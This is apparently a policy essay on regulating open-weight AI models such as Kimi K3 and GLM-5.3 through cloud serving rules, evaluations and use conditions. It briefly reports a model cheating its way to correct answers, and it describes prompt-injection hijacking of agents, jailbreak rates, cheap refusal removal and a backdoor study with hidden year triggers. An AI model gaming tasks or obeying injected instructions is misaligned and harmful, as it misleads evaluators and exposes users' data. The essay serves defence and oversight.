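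Real machines fall short of such limits. In March 2025 Awni Hannun, a researcher at Apple, ran a 4-bit copy of a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights on a desktop Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory. The model generated just over 20 tokens a second, about half the limit that the same calculation gives for the Mac. If the old server also ran at half its limit, a hacking task of a million tokens would take more than three days.

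Heavier compression makes models easier to fit in memory. *Kimi K2.5*, by quochuydev, lists the model of that name, which has about one trillion weights, at 1.09 terabytes with 8 bits per weight and 247 gigabytes with 1.8. The same compression would shrink K3 to almost 700 gigabytes, still too much for the 512-gigabyte Mac. Compression also reduces quality somewhat. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, reported in 2025 that a 3-bit version of a DeepSeek model scored within about a point of the original on a coding benchmark. Quality usually drops quickly below 3 bits, and K3's weights already have little precision to lose.

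| Way to run K3 | Rough cost | What a company could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Buying answers from an inference provider | $3 per million tokens read, $15 per million written | The provider knows the model and the customer, and could read the questions |
| Renting a server with eight new accelerators | $40 an hour | The cloud company knows the customer and the machine, but not the model |
| Buying the same server | Half a million dollars | The seller knows the buyer |
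| Using an old server with ordinary memory | Perhaps tens of thousands of dollars | Almost nothing |

### What a cloud company can see

A company that runs a model for its customers knows which model it is, and it can also check models that customers upload. Amazon, for example, lets customers import altered versions of DeepSeek's smaller models. Amazon then holds the weights, so it could use the same provenance tests as a hub.

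A company that rents out bare machines knows much less, because the customer installs the software. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that cloud companies can probably tell what type of work a customer is doing, such as training or running a model, and how much computing it uses. They mostly have this information already, for billing and maintenance. To find out more, such as whether a customer ran a particular evaluation, they would need access to the customer's code and data.

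Newer research suggests the same. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used the power consumption of a single Nvidia H200 chip to distinguish between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. This method would show that a customer was running a model, but not whether it was K3 or a tested model of similar size.

Inspecting customers' machines would show which models they run, but businesses rent the machines partly to keep their data private. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, although they technically could.

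*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that monitoring these customers might need advances in confidential computing. This technology keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it, and can prove to an outsider which program the chip is running. With open weights, the machine could report the hash of the weights it had loaded, and the cloud company could compare that with a list of tested models without seeing the customer's questions. A fine-tuned copy would have a different hash, so it would still need a provenance test.

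Until such proofs are practical, a law could require customers who rent large machines to declare which models they run. Established companies would mostly tell the truth, since lying would be a pointless risk. Criminals would lie, but investigators could later use the false declarations against them.

### A duty not to serve untested models

The most direct rule would bar companies from selling access to a large model until an approved evaluator had tested it. The evaluator would not need Moonshot's help, because the provider already has the weights. One certificate could cover every provider and also satisfy an upload gate at Hugging Face.

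Training compute would be a poor threshold for this rule. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the main American and European thresholds have all measured the computing used to train a model and ignored the computing used to run it. K3 also seems to fall below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. It has 104 billion active weights, so its main training run took about 10^25 operations if Moonshot used as much text as for Kimi K2. Moonshot may have used twice as much, since it trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion more tokens, according to Microsoft's *Moonshot AI* catalogue page, but that would still be only a fifth of the threshold. Counting weights is simpler, and a threshold of 100 billion would easily cover K3.

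Two kinds of certificate would make sense. A provider that offers a model as a managed service can filter questions and close accounts, so a model that is dangerous without its safeguards might still be acceptable there. When customers run the model themselves on rented machines, the certificate should depend on how the model behaves without its refusals.

The law also has to say which company is responsible. When K3 runs through Microsoft and Fireworks, Fireworks loads the weights, so it should need the certificate. Microsoft should have to check that Fireworks has one. A routing service like OpenRouter should have to check its providers too. Otherwise it could send Americans' questions to a foreign provider that had tested nothing.

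The main drawback is delay. A provider that now lists a model within days might wait weeks for a test, while Moonshot would go on selling access from China. A deadline for evaluators would shorten the delay, and so would letting providers start testing when a developer first sells access. With K3, testing could then have started more than a week earlier, although evaluators could not have removed the model's refusals until they had the weights.

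### Identifying and reporting customers

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal from that January, would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with hacking. The companies would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* explains that each report would have been due within 15 days and would have covered the computing used and the security of the weights. The proposal did not restrict running a finished model.

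The bureau received 522 comments, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Some commenters feared that honest developers would move to foreign clouds to avoid the identity checks. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that the measures would not work and that collecting customers' details would create new privacy risks. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, advised the bureau to go ahead with the identity checks alone, because reporting would first require the bureau to decide which models had dangerous "potential capabilities". A serving rule with certificates would avoid much of that difficulty for cloud companies, since they would check a document and leave the judgement to evaluators.

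President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty in January 2025. The identity checks were based on a separate 2021 order, but in March 2025 AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The bureau does not seem to have finalized it since.

Heim and colleagues proposed going further, with cloud companies protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records of large customers, verifying what those customers report, and cutting off the ones that break the rules. One of their examples of enforcement is refusing to deploy an unlicensed model, which is close to the serving rule. But they focused on companies that rent out raw computing power and excluded services that sell ready-made models. No country seems to have adopted the whole scheme.

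The American cloud rule now in force, an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, controls chip exports. A seller needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre providing a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally repealed most of the January 2025 export framework, including its control on the weights of closed models.

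The new rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed and precision. That is about 760 H200 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. The rule restricts Chinese customers but not Chinese models, so an American provider can sell K3 to Americans without a licence, and an American criminal can rent a server to run it.

An identification rule meant for dangerous models would have to start at a much lower level and include domestic customers. Anyone who rents eight of the newest accelerators can run K3, so eight would be a natural threshold. This would also cover many university laboratories and start-ups, but checking a company's registration and an employee's identity is a modest burden for a customer who spends $40 an hour. The cloud company could keep the records itself and hand them over only under a court order. The records would be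 most useful after an attack, when investigators want to know who was using a particular machine.

A customer could not evade a threshold set that low by splitting up an order. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a customer whom one cloud company refuses can spread its work over several others. This tactic works well for training, where a customer might divide 10,000 chips into small lots. But running K3 takes at least eight of these chips, closely connected because they exchange data for every token, and spreading them across several companies would make the model very slow.

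### Foreign clouds

American rules don't bind a cloud company in Shanghai, and Moonshot itself sells access to K3. American officials have more influence over data centres that use American chips, because they can attach conditions to exports, as the November rule does. In principle, they could make a licence depend on a promise not to serve untested models.

Experience with Chinese customers suggests that such a condition would be hard to enforce. Tan describes a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, which was legal at the time. Customers can hide behind shell companies and VPNs, and the bureau already struggles to police exports of the chips themselves. Tan also reports a fear that heavy checks would push data centres in Southeast Asia towards Chinese chips, and Washington would then lose influence there as well as sales.

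Identity checks might also drive abroad some of the customers that American intelligence agencies most want to watch. The agencies can legally obtain information from American cloud companies about foreigners outside the United States, so an attacker who rents a server in Virginia is easier to watch than one who rents in Jakarta.

A rule could still cover foreign services that sell to American businesses by barring those businesses, which have offices in the United States, from buying access to untested models. This would work much like conditions on the businesses that use AI, but it would not affect a foreign attacker.

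### Smaller and cheaper models

The size of these models is only a temporary obstacle to running them. Thunder Compute says the older Kimi K2.6 runs on a server with Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips, which the company rents out from $1.09 an hour, apparently per chip. At that price, eight would cost less than $9 an hour. Many more companies have such chips to offer.

Developers also keep getting more ability out of fewer weights. If the number of weights needed to match K3 halved every year, which is only an assumption, an equally capable model would have about 200 billion weights in under four years and fit on a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. In five years it would fall below the 100-billion threshold. Lowering the threshold would keep the model within the rule, but the rule would do little because people could run the model at home.

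More computing power can partly make up for a smaller model, for instance by letting it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. An attacker who relies on this needs more chips, and might need a cloud company again. Such heavy use could in principle attract attention, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* doubts that it would stand out, because heavy use is normal for cloud customers.

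So a serving rule would mostly provide a delay, probably of a few years for each level of capability. The delay could be very useful if defenders used it to repair software or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but it would be of little use if governments treated the rule as a permanent solution.

### Stolen computing time

Hackers regularly steal access to cloud accounts, and Fireworks linked its October breach to criminals who resell stolen access to AI models. A thief using a stolen account passes every identity check because the account belongs to a real customer.

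A thief who steals an account with an inference provider can use only the models the provider offers, with whatever filters it applies. An account that can rent machines is more dangerous, because the thief can install any model. But renting a $40-an-hour server for a week adds almost $7,000 to the victim's bill, and a cloud company can look for customers who suddenly start renting expensive chips. It has a financial reason to look, since it often has to refund the victim.

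A patient intelligence service can buy its own servers, so it would not need stolen accounts. Ansari examined 20 ways to control how people run models and found that commercial technology already exists for 15, but that none was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

### Who is still covered

A serving rule would cover nearly everyone who buys access to a large model from an American company, including software firms that build K3 into their products, employees who use those products, and nontechnical people who would never rent a server. They would get tested models without doing anything, and the provider could withdraw a model for all of them at once if a later test found a serious problem.

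The rule would probably also work on most businesses that run large models on rented machines, provided the law made them declare what they run. It would not cover companies that own their machines, or anyone using a small model, many of which can run on a laptop.

Among attackers, it would mainly hinder people with some skill and little money, who could not buy a half-million-dollar server and would rather not show identification to rent one. Some would settle for a smaller model or an old server that takes days per task, and others would turn to a foreign cloud. MacCarthy's argument that a ban could work through companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft is therefore stronger for the largest models than for open-weight models in general.

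## Testing published models and setting conditions on their use

If hubs or cloud companies must refuse untested models, someone has to test them. CAISI has tested Chinese models since 2025, mostly by running their published weights. Its results could be used to decide who in the United States may use a model and for what, but current American restrictions depend on which company or country a model comes from.

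### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first comparison on September 30, 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

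The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Evaluators tried to hijack AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email, by feeding them malicious instructions mid-task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

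CAISI did not need DeepSeek's help to do this. CAISI (2026) describes its April 2026 test of a later model, V4 Pro. Staff ran the weights on cloud machines with Nvidia chips, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. They checked that the model was working properly by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, then ran nine benchmarks in five fields.

To combine the results, CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

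pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

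The table lists CAISI's other main tests of Chinese models.

| Model | Weights public | CAISI's results | Main finding on hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 6, 2025 | Published December 12 | 40% on a benchmark called Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | June 16, 2026 | Finished July 8, published July 17 | Similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February |
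| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 27, 2026 | Published July 23 | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the best American models |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Due in late August 2026 | Published September 17 | Most capable open-weight model so far |

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In CAISI's censorship tests, the model's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the effect.

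Unlike the other models, Kimi K3 was tested before its weights were public. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published results four days before Moonshot released the weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they ran only some of their hacking tests because of the way the model was hosted. One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but K3 never managed to run its own code on the target. The best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

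In the other test, the models attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most reliable American models. Ten attempts are too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker can keep trying, and at a 10% success rate, 20 attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no defenders, and its builders had deliberately left a way through it.

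Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Laboratories in several countries examined the model after its release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on October 30 that found the model more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported. In tests by the private firm Irregular, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least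 once (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

CAISI took 22 days to finish its assessment of GLM-5.2, so a rule that based cloud companies' permission to offer a model on CAISI's results would delay them by about three weeks unless it let them offer the model provisionally.

### Criticism of the comparisons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The administration had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and look for malign influence in them. Eric Hartford, who publishes open models with their refusals removed, replied that the evaluation had found no backdoor, spyware or data theft, and called it politics presented as science. The Global Times has made the same complaint about American tests in general.

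Hartford was right about what the evaluation did not find. But a model that follows a stranger's instructions 12 times as often is a problem for a business that connects it to customers' email, wherever the model comes from. It would have been fairer to describe this as a fault of certain models and to name any American open models that share it.

Some of the cost comparisons were narrow. In 2025 CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. When it compared costs for V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that were clearly weaker or much more expensive, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks. CAISI published that result, so it probably was not trying only to make Chinese models look bad.

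DeepSeek's own figures suggested V4 Pro was about as good as two-month-old American models, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. They differ partly because developers choose which benchmarks to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its set beforehand and included private tests, which developers cannot train on. V4 Pro scored 44% on a private programming test and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, but on the best-known public one the gap was only seven points, 74% against 81%. Private tests are therefore better evidence of ability, but outsiders cannot check them, and a company that lost customers because of a private score would have good grounds to object. V4 Pro's hacking score was also partly an estimate from a sample of the tasks.

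Independent measurements have mostly agreed with CAISI. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, and Barry's study for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, has a commercial interest in its finding that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, but others can repeat the test.

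### What the tests can miss

A model can pass every test and still misbehave on a rare input. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a benchmark that never mentioned 2024 would not have revealed it.

Hidden triggers are hard to find by testing prompts. If a trigger turns up by chance in one of every million prompts, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Evaluators would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance. Someone planting a trigger would choose a much rarer one, such as a random password, which no practical number of prompts would find. Researchers can also search the weights for hidden behaviour, but no method does this reliably yet.

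Nobody seems to have publicly shown a deliberate trigger in a leading Chinese model. The nearest case is from November 2025, when the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with severe flaws 19% of the time on ordinary requests and 27% when told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the difference was probably a side effect of training. About 400 prompts of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference of that size, but only if evaluators thought to mention Tibet. Adding a list of sensitive subjects to every evaluation would take little effort.

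Ordinary tests can also get a model's ability wrong. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Irregular's finding that the model reached some correct answers by breaking the rules, which would inflate its score. Scores can also be too low, because attackers may give a model better tools and more time than the evaluators did.

Refusal rates describe a model only as its developer released it, because people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI (2026) notes of GLM-5.2. The House committees that investigated Chinese models estimate that cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to 3–6% cost $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

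### Bans on government devices and purchases

Governments began restricting DeepSeek months before CAISI tested it. In January 2025, within days of R1's release, the US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek, and the Pentagon began blocking the chatbot's website after some staff connected to it. Texas banned the app from state devices on January 31, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Parts of the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, also barred it from staff devices.

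These bans mainly concerned data. The chatbot sends what users type to servers in China, so keeping it off official phones makes sense however well the model behaves. That concern does not apply to DeepSeek's weights running on an American machine, and a ban on the app alone does not cover them. Officials who want to control the model itself need to write rules for purchases and contracts.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, does this for one company. It directs the Pentagon to remove from its systems AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and bars contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, with waivers for purposes such as research. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a later one would be an easy place to add other developers or a testing condition.

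A broader bill from June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would keep Chinese AI out of all federal agencies, with limited exceptions for research and counterterrorism (MarketBeat's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*). To comply, agencies would have to know which AI models they use. Reuters reported in September 2026 that a government website for searching proposed federal regulations was using a model from Alibaba, even though the FBI accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

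### The advisory, the House report and the disclosure plan

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. According to Bot Mutiny, they assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory gives companies a reason to worry about where a model came from, but it cannot require them to stop using it. Distillation also has little to do with whether a model is safe. Moonshot denies distilling other companies' models to make K3, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks Anthropic's Fable came out too late for distilling it to have helped K3 much.

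The House committees published their report on November 20. Bot Mutiny describes what the three companies they investigated were doing.

- Airbnb uses altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, on American providers' machines, in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Another altered model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash had put 25 Chinese model families into significant use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs.
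- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified it.

The committees do not accuse any of them of breaking the law. They make 12 recommendations, and Smalley (2026) lists the main ones in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The committees recommend that Congress and the administration build an American open-weight programme, set a standard for recording where models come from, and create an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components inside a product. They also recommend evaluating Chinese models systematically and barring them from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban on federal use would have a narrow waiver process.

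The proposed ban on Chinese models in federal systems would leave the proposed evaluations with little effect, since a good result could at most help a model get a waiver. It would be better to use the results to decide which functions a model may perform, and to ban Chinese models outright only from work such as intelligence, where even a small chance of a hidden trigger is unacceptable.

DoorDash told the committees that it could move most uses to another model almost immediately, but that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months. A rule that took effect overnight could therefore break working products.

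The administration has considered a milder measure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, cites three people who said that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim would be to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. In November it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb said that it overwhelmingly uses American models and runs the few Chinese ones, all open, through approved American providers. The Chinese embassy objected to politicising technology.

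A notice reading only "uses a Chinese model" would not distinguish a tested model on an American server from an untested one. Naming the exact model and who tested it would be more useful. A rule requiring this could also cover American and European models, and customers could then avoid any untested model.

### Bans by origin and conditions by test result

The Entity List restricts what American companies may send to a listed organisation, not what they may take from it. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but an American company can still download Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and build a product on it. Representative Bill Huizenga's April 2026 bill would have the government identify Chinese and Russian companies that improperly copy American models, and consider adding them to the list or imposing sanctions under emergency powers (Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI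 Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026)). Sanctions could also cover payments, which would affect subscriptions more than free downloads.

Under the 2019 supply-chain order, the Commerce Department can ban transactions in foreign technology or allow them on conditions, which could include a safety test. In June 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The power covers only technology from countries that the United States treats as adversaries, but Commerce could use test results to decide how to treat each model from those countries.

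Senator Josh Hawley went much further in January 2025 with a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. It relied on the penalties in export-control law, which go up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Commentators pointed out that this could make downloading a DeepSeek model a crime. The bill has not passed.

A ban by origin is simple if the origin is known, because nobody has to run a test, argue about a threshold or wait three weeks. It also guards against hidden triggers, which tests may never find. But origin is a poor guide to what a model can do, as the table shows.

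| Model | Ban on Chinese models | Condition based on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model that sorts customer emails | Banned | Allowed after a light test, or exempt |
| GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed | Banned | Restricted because of its hacking ability |
| Leaked French model such as Miqu | Allowed | Needs a test |
| American open model with strong hacking skills | Allowed | Restricted on the same terms as GLM-5.3 |
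| Chinese model with an undetectable trigger | Banned | Probably allowed |

The last row gives the best argument for origin rules, which is strongest for military networks and power grids. A hidden trigger in an email sorter with no access to anything important could do little damage. A sensible system would therefore treat origin as one factor in the most sensitive work and rely on test results everywhere else.

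### Proposals to test and restrict

Daniel Remler of the think tank CNAS argues that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. Remler's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes testing the models, setting standards, and then imposing restrictions. Setting standards before restricting models lets companies find out in advance what would get a model restricted. Otherwise, a restriction that follows an alarming test result can look as improvised as the order against Anthropic in June.

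A separate CNAS (2026) report from June argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are. It distinguishes the risks of Beijing using AI systems directly from the risks of Chinese models spreading widely. Test-based conditions can address some of the risks from widespread use, such as security weaknesses in products. They do little about economic dependence, because businesses may find a model that passes every test the hardest to give up.

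In Just Security, MacCarthy proposes making market access conditional on tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Regulators could withdraw a model if later tests found a new fault. MacCarthy mentions several possible testers, including a government-supervised industry body, as proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and a network of auditors run by CAISI. In the long term, MacCarthy would prefer a neutral international agency.

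MacCarthy treats the July test of K3 as evidence that such reviews are feasible. The test is good evidence that evaluators can measure hacking ability quickly, but it covered only one field and involved no decision about whether the model could be used. A regulator would also need a pass mark, and K3's results show how hard it is to choose one. K3 was far behind the best American models but still took over a whole simulated network once.

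MacCarthy also defends the condition by pointing to China's own approval rules for chatbots. That comparison supports a similar rule for American services but not for weights, which the Chinese rules do not cover.

MacCarthy would leave distillation complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American companies' rights. That would keep intellectual property out of safety policy, which is a good idea. But a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power covers physical goods, not data sent over the internet. The commission could probably block the import of a server with K3 installed, but not a download of the model.

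The companies that signed the summer letter against restricting Chinese models would probably object that start-ups could not wait for a certificate on every derivative, and that a rule covering only Chinese models would take away cheap tools while leaving equally capable American ones alone. Both objections are reasonable, but a size threshold and the same rules for American and Chinese models would largely answer them.

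Chinese critics doubt that American and Chinese models would be treated equally. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), an editorial in a state newspaper, accuses Washington of blaming China while distilling Chinese models. The suspicion has some basis, since a bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). CAISI could weaken the complaint by running the same tests on American open models and publishing the results in the same format and just as quickly. The White House's exemption of open models from pre-release review makes this harder, because it removes one occasion for testing American ones.

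### A hospital supplier with a renamed model

Suppose Alibaba publishes a Qwen model with eight billion parameters. A hobbyist trains it further on medical text and uploads it as "ClinicNotes" without saying that it is based on Qwen. A software company in Ohio downloads it, compresses it and builds it into a program that drafts discharge letters. A hospital buys the program, which is sold under a third name.

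Alibaba does not know that the hospital exists. The hobbyist knows about Qwen but not about the hospital. The engineer who chose the model at the software company could probably identify it as Qwen in a minute, because a Qwen model's settings file usually includes the word "Qwen", but may never have looked or may have left. The company's sales staff and lawyers, the hospital and its patients know only the product's name. Cursor's users were in much the same position before an outsider identified the Moonshot model.

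The disclosure plan would require the software company to post a notice, but only if it knew about Qwen or had a duty to find out. A bill of materials would record Qwen if everyone who handled the model had passed the information on, but the hobbyist did not. A ban on Chinese models in federal contract work would apply if the customer were a veterans' hospital, which is federal, but not if it were private. If the ban applied, the company might stop using the model for all its customers, since keeping two versions is expensive.

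The hospital has the best chance of finding out which base model the supplier used, since it can refuse to buy. Its contract could require the supplier to name the model, or run a provenance test if it cannot, and to report any change of model. The supplier can run the test more easily because it holds the weights. The contract should also make the supplier pay for replacing the model if its answer is false. Large hospital groups could insist on these terms, but a rural clinic would probably need a regulator to require them in all such contracts.

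A drafting program with eight billion parameters is unlikely to be the best hacking tool available to anyone, so CAISI's exploit tests matter little here. Hijacking tests matter much more, because a patient's uploaded document could contain a hidden instruction to copy other people's records. The hospital needs to know how often the program would follow such an instruction. The hobbyist's training may have raised or lowered that rate, so a good result for the original Qwen model would not be enough. Someone would have to test the finished program, including its filters and its access to records.

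If the test went badly, the hospital might need months to replace a program that doctors use every day. In the meantime, the hospital could keep using the program to draft letters but immediately switch off its access to other patients' records, which would remove most of the danger.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

Conditions on use bind people who have customers, contracts or a regulator. The person who attacked South Korea's banks in the autumn of 2026 presumably had none of these. The attacker reportedly used the DeepSeek model that the House Homeland Security Committee mentions.

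South Korea had already restricted DeepSeek. In February 2025, several ministries blocked its chatbot on their computers, and the privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended for about two months. These measures protected officials' and users' data but could not have been expected to stop an attack from outside.

A serving rule might have affected the attacker if they had rented a machine or bought answers in a country with such a rule, but not if they had used DeepSeek's own service or run a small version on their own computer.

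The attacks also weaken the argument that a model is safe because it trails the frontier. In May, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind. Public reports do not establish how much of the work the model did and how much depended on the attacker's skill, but a model well behind the best American ones was apparently good enough to help breach major banks. A bank would learn more from testing whether a model can break into its current systems than from knowing how far the model trails the frontier.

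A bank can run an open-weight model against its own network to find out what an attacker could do with the same model. A blanket ban on Chinese models would stop American banks from doing this, while attackers could still use the models. Any rule on use should therefore let security teams run restricted models on isolated machines.
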